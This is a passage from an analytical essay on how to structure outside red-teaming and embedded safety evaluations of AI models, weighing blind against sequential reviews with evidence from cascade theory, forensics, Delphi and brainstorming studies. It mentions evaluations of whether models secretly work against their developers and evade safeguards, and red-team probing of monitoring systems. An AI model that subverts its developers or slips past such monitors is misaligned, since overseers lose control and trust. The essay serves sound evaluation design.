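| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an incident, or unannounced | Teams that come at different times see different systems |
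| On what terms? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | The terms can ban contact between teams or allow it |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report ends the blindness of every team still working |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | An urgent repair may show one team what the other has found |

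Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. That schedule makes sense for a company that changes quickly. But if two teams worked this way, each could read the other's first report, so they could stay blind to each other for three months at most.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control, and have no other significant business with the company. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to say publicly how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. Evaluators should disclose their methods and the limits on their access. They should be protected against retaliation,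 including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of the company's highly privileged employees.

The condition about several organisations is the most relevant to the choice between blind and sequential review, but the letter doesn't cover whether evaluators should see each other's work before reaching a conclusion. If they do, their differences will probably shrink before anyone can publish them. The letter also calls for evaluators across a range of risk areas, which improves coverage but gives two evaluators few chances to find the same flaw.

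### What was in place by December 2026

Anthropic's first embedded partner, announced in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, which seems to conflict with the letter's condition on independence. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Anthropic has since given six METR employees the access described earlier.

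On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, ending in two public reports |
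| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's part covers one training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a further assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its staff will work on site. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027.

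OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Critics said it fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an interview that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

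Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what an employee tells it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms improve on those of the summer exercise, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the public summary of their 61-page report.

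### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets and denied it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)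 quotes both accounts. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committee that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI replied publicly on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

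Whichever it is, employees who remain at OpenAI have a reason to say less to evaluators, and the three researchers said that former colleagues were becoming afraid to speak. This affects any design that relies on conversations with staff. Korbak's account, if accurate, also shows how exposed an employee is when the limits are unclear. A blind parallel campaign would also require employees to remember what each team was allowed to know about the others. Written rules for each team would protect both the staff and the design.

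### Can embedded teams stay blind?

Two teams inside one company could probably stay blind to each other for a few weeks. They would need separate rooms, accounts and contacts, and the developer would have to hold back fixes that might reveal one team's success. OpenAI's restrictions on staff contact and internal messages would help, since one team's findings could reach the other through either. But they also make it harder for evaluators to find anything. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing". A rule against discussing other teams' findings would protect blindness and restrict evaluators much less than keeping them away from most of the staff.

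Whether the four assessors at OpenAI are blind to each other matters little at present, because they have different tasks. Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping, since both look for models that act against their developers' wishes. Keeping those two blind to each other would be worthwhile if their work covers some of the same training.

The summer exercise at OpenAI was a missed chance to compare two teams. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the same monitoring system over the same three weeks, and OpenAI received a single report. If the researchers had worked separately and reported before talking to each other, the overlap in their findings would have given a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities remained. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, and each might have found less alone, but working separately would have required little extra time, access or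 coordination.

Staying blind to the developer's own view is much harder, as it is for METR's staff at Anthropic. Transluce will even receive documents from OpenAI's safety case, the company's argument that its model is safe enough.

The way a company words a task can also suggest an answer. OpenAI describes Apollo's task as assessing four claims, one of which is that training "did not incentivize subversion". In its own announcement, Apollo treats this as an open question. Apollo has worked on this subject for years and is unlikely to change its mind because of the wording. A less experienced team that started from the company's wording might look for evidence that the claim is true before looking for evidence that it is false.

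## Designs that start blind and share findings later

In a blind-then-share design, two teams first test the model and report independently, then read each other's results and continue testing. The first round gives the developer separate verdicts and shows how much the teams' findings overlap. In the second round, the teams can check, combine and build on each other's findings.

### Sealed reports and a fixed date

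Before testing starts, the developer sets a disclosure date and writes down who will receive what on that date. All the teams test the same frozen checkpoint. By that date, each team hands in a sealed report with its findings, the areas where it found nothing, and its verdict. A person who has no other contact with the teams holds the reports.

The date for sharing findings must not depend on results. If the developer opened the reports as soon as one team found something serious, the other teams would learn from the timing that something had been found. Teams also should not decide for themselves when to look. *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people guessing an unknown fact could either get a private clue or see earlier participants' guesses, but not both. Once there were two or more earlier guesses,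 most people chose to see the guesses too often.

A probability gives the developer more information than a verdict of "adequate" or "inadequate". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the theory, explains that an information cascade can't start if every person's answer shifts at least slightly with their own evidence. A team that privately doubts a favourable consensus might still say "adequate", but its doubts would lower the probability it reports from, say, 90 per cent to 75.

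All the reports go out at once, so no team's opinion comes first. If the teams then meet to discuss them, the least prestigious team should speak first. The same review notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority for this reason, and that some modern courts, such as US Navy courts, do something similar.

In the second round, teams try to reproduce findings that only one of them made, investigate disagreements, test areas nobody covered, and check whether minor weaknesses combine into a serious one. In the forty-flaw example, two teams that spend 60 per cent of their time blind and the rest on flaws that neither has found would find about 24.8 flaws, compared with 23.0 for two fully blind teams and about 24.9 for two working in sequence. The mixed design therefore gets nearly all the benefit of the sequence and still produces an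 overlap between the teams' findings, though from a shorter blind search.

Teams may change their ratings in the second round, but each change is recorded with the old rating, the new one and the reason. If the firm raises its estimate of the danger from 20 to 50 per cent because it has reproduced the lab's jailbreak, it has new evidence for the change. If it lowers its estimate only because the other two teams were less concerned, the developer should give more weight to its first estimate.

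### How many reviewers should decide blind

Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied the effects of forcing a few people, whom economists call guinea pigs, to decide before they can copy anyone. He considered the policy from the viewpoints of a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and a firm trying to sell a product. Guinea pigs reveal what they know, which helps everyone after them, but they have to decide without anyone else's help.

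Suppose 20 reviewers judge a model's safeguards in turn, following the rules of the invented cascade example, where each team's own tests are right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how many of the 20 verdicts would be wrong on average.

| Reviewers who must decide blind | Wrong verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 3.4 |
| All 20 | 6.0 |

Five is the best number here. With 100 reviewers it would be 15, a smaller share of the total. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) reports that for large groups the best number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. With only five reviewers, forcing anyone to follow their own tests isn't worthwhile, because the first two do so in any case, and if the third must too, only two reviewers are left to benefit.

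Starting blind can still be worth the trouble for a developer with three teams. The example counts every wrong verdict as a loss, which makes sense when each person is buying something. A developer acts only on the final judgement, so a team that is wrong in its sealed report does no harm if it corrects itself in the second round. Every team can therefore work blind first and see the others' findings later, though the teams will duplicate some searching.

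How a team treats a tie between its own tests and the earlier verdicts also matters. If reviewers toss a coin, the formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives a 25 per cent chance that a long sequence of reviews settles on the wrong answer. If they follow their own tests, the chance is about 15.5 per cent. The developer could instruct teams in the second round to keep their own rating when there is a tie.

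For long series of reviews, such as quarterly assessments of one company, Peres and colleagues propose a different remedy. Each reviewer ignores the earlier verdicts with a probability inversely proportional to the reviewer's place in the sequence. Wrong cascades then eventually break, and the chance of an error falls at the same rate. Later reviewers do not need to know which of their predecessors judged independently. A company could therefore commission an occasional review from someone who has not read the earlier ones. However, the proof applies only if the right answer never changes, and a company's safeguards change over time.

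### Sharing in more than one step

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a mathematical treatment of designs that start blind and share findings later. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, see some of the earlier customers' ratings, and choose among products of unknown quality. If everyone sees every earlier rating, customers can settle on an inferior product because the better one got a few bad ratings by chance. In the paper's simplest remedy, several separate "focus groups" try the products without seeing each other's ratings, and everyone who comes later sees all the results.

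This prevents herding but wastes effort, because the size of the first round doesn't depend on how clear the early results are. So Immorlica and colleagues add a middle layer of customers, each of whom sees the results of only some focus groups. If one product is clearly better, these customers choose it. If the two are close, chance will have favoured different products in different groups, so the middle layer keeps trying both.

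A developer with four blind teams could copy this by giving the first two reports to one follow-up team and the other two to another, then having a last reviewer read everything. Where the reports disagree, the follow-up teams would start from different impressions, so the second round would not depend entirely on a single impression.

Two rules in the paper are useful even without the middle layer. Before any results exist, the planner decides who will see which ones, so the selection can't favour one conclusion. And whoever receives a report also receives everything its writer had seen, so the reader can tell which opinions are independent. The scheme still works with some leakage between groups, which is reassuring for a developer who has to make an urgent repair halfway through. But the proofs concern a handful of products that many customers try, whereas a red team has countless possible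 attacks and needs only one that works.

### What to leave out of the second team's brief

A later team may look where the first team succeeded because it is more likely to succeed there too. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, analysed a similar conflict between what is good for the next person and what is good for everyone. In their model, people arrive one by one and choose between two options. Only a planner sees how earlier choices turned out, and the planner decides what to tell each newcomer.

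In their example, the first option's reward is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 5, and the second's any value from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first person takes the first option. If the planner then reveals the result, the second person tries the other option only if the first one's reward was below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone keeps choosing the first option, even if the second would give 5.

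Suppose instead that the planner only recommends an option, and recommends the second whenever the first paid less than 1. A person who gets this advice knows that the first option paid between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second option's average is at least as good, so the person loses nothing on average by following the advice, and the chance of exploring doubles to one in three. The planner can recommend the second option to later people even when the first paid more than 1, because for them the advice may mean that somebody has already tried the second option and done well. After a few people, someone will have tried it, whatever the first option paid.

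This suggests giving a second red team a list of areas to attack without the reasons for choosing them. The list would mix areas where the first team succeeded with areas nobody had searched. The team couldn't tell which were which, so it would have no reason to neglect the unsearched ones. The planner in the model withholds information but never lies, and the developer shouldn't lie either. Everyone in the model also knows the planner's rule for giving advice, so the developer could tell the team that the list is mixed.

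Kremer and colleagues also show that the planner does best when people know nothing about their place in the queue. A red team that doesn't know whether it is first or third can't assume that the easy flaws are gone. Any money the planner has should all go toward persuading the second person to explore. A developer might similarly pay the second team extra for findings outside the first team's areas.

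*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* adds that a planner would want people to lean against the prevailing view, and to lean harder the more likely that view is to be right. After a favourable first report, the second team's brief could be to prove the report wrong.

Unlike the people in these models, a red team can be instructed and paid to explore, so the developer depends less on choosing carefully what to disclose. A red team also runs its own tests and may discover the reason for an instruction within a day, while the newcomers in Kremer and colleagues' model have no evidence of their own. Immorlica and colleagues also doubt that people readily follow recommendations that come without supporting information, so an expert team may ignore an unexplained list.

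### Fingerprints, forecasts and brainstorming

Forensic scientists use a version of this design for a single examiner. In sequential unmasking, which Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, the examiner interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. In 2015, Dror, Thompson and colleagues extended the idea to other comparisons, such as fingerprints, and called it linear sequential unmasking. The examiner may revise the first analysis after seeing the suspect's print, but the revisions are limited and must be recorded.

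Such records can help reveal errors. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) had 170 examiners mark the features they saw in a crime-scene print and then compare it with a clear one. In 90 per cent of the cases in which examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features during the comparison. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added nearly all the matching features after seeing the second print. Most changes were therefore compatible with a correct answer, but a reviewer who looked for unusually large ones would have caught the error. A developer could check its record of changed ratings for unusually large changes too.

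In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for military forecasting, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again. In an early experiment that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody knew the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the experts became more accurate.

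*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The first comparison is more relevant to red teams, because a purely blind design also averages separate severity ratings. However, many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. This favours sharing evidence over sharing ratings.

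Searching for flaws resembles generating ideas. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that people who took turns to speak produced about half as many ideas as the same number working alone. The main cause was waiting, since people who have to listen can't think or speak. Red teams on separate computers don't have to wait for a turn, so the result is a weak argument for keeping them apart.

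Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) tested the mixed design in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. Forty-four students in groups of four invented products, either together for half an hour or alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. The groups that started alone had more and better ideas, and were better at picking out their best. Building on other people's ideas did not lead to better ideas. That is discouraging for a second round meant to combine findings, but red teams can test whether a combined attack works, whereas a product idea can sound better than it is.

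Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of points over several rounds. Some people never saw their partners' routes, some saw them in every round, and some saw them only at intervals. Isolated people produced the widest range of routes, including many of the best, but did worse on average. Constant contact improved the average, but groups found the best route less often. Groups with intermittent contact had nearly as good an average as those in constant contact, and found the best route about as often as isolated people did. Their stronger members also kept learning from weaker ones, which didn't happen when contact was constant. Anyone can quickly check a route's length or whether a jailbreak works, so the experiment is a better guide to sharing jailbreaks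 than to sharing doubtful evidence, such as signs of deception in a transcript.

### Four things to hand over

When the disclosure date arrives, the developer has to choose what to release.

| Handed over | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A second independent sample of the same model | Repeated work, and no way to combine findings |
| Areas covered | Less repetition, while each team keeps its own methods | Teams may avoid an area that someone searched badly |
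| Findings without verdicts | Teams can reproduce, vary and combine attacks | The search may narrow |
| Everything | Teams can check each other's reasoning and ratings | Later ratings are no longer separate evidence |

If teams receive no findings from the first round, the second round just continues it, which makes sense only if the teams' findings overlapped too little to support an estimate. If teams receive a list of areas already tested, it is more useful when it includes the hours spent and the access used, since "translated requests" might mean a week of testing in twelve languages or an afternoon in French.

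Sharing findings without verdicts is the best choice in most cases, because it gives a later team something to work with and leaves the rating to it. This doesn't work when the first team has found nothing, because an empty list amounts to a verdict of "adequate". The developer could then share only the areas the first team examined, or hold the report back until the second round ends.

Teams can share their verdicts last, as in sequential unmasking. They read each other's findings and write down their revised ratings before seeing how the others rated the same flaws. The developer's own verdict should come after that. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* shows that an early public signal can leave everyone worse off if it is only slightly better than each person's own evidence. For example, if the developer's verdict is right 71 per cent of the time and each team's tests are right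 70 per cent of the time, every team should defer to the developer, and the campaign is right 71 per cent of the time. Without the developer's verdict, a long sequence of teams would be right about 84 per cent of the time.

### One informed team and one blind team

After a first team has reported, the developer can also start two more teams at the same time and give the report to only one of them. The overlap between the blind team's findings and the first team's helps estimate how many flaws are still undiscovered. The informed team checks and extends the first team's findings. Comparing the new flaws each team finds shows whether the report helped or narrowed the search, which neither a blind nor a sequential campaign can show alone.

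One such campaign is weak evidence because the two teams may differ in skill, so the developer should swap their roles from one campaign to the next. Even with equal teams, luck would hide a moderate advantage. In the forty-flaw example, where the informed team finds about two more new flaws than the blind one, the average gap would reach twice its standard error after roughly four to six campaigns. Running that many is expensive, but a company that tests several models a year with the same outside teams could collect the data within a year or two.

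### Has anyone tried it, and does it come too late?

No AI developer or evaluator appears to have published a red-teaming campaign with sealed first reports, a fixed disclosure date, a second round and a record of changed ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic follow part of this design by receiving outside teams' findings separately, but they have not described a later round in which the teams read each other's reports. The closest equivalent may come about unintentionally, once assessors embedded in the same company start reading each other's quarterly reports. For this to be useful, the assessors would have to examine the same question and record their ratings before reading each other's reports.

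Each team's reports should be sealed from the other teams but not from the developer, who wants to hear about a severe jailbreak on the day a team finds it. Otherwise, findings could arrive too late to affect the release. Teams can report anything dangerous at once to a member of staff who arranges the repair and has no say in the other teams' work. The repair may still tip off another team, so the developer should record its date and treat later findings in that area as no longer blind.

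The second round doesn't have to delay the release much. If three teams split their ten testing days into six blind and four shared, with a day in between to read each other's findings, the campaign in the schedule example takes 19 days instead of 18. But a team with only four days, like SecureBio with GPT-6 Astra, would have two days blind and two shared, with no time for reading. That team would do better to spend all four days blind and share findings after the release.

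A second round that finishes after release is still useful for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change the filters at any time and use the results for the next model. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Both rounds therefore have to finish before an open-weight release.
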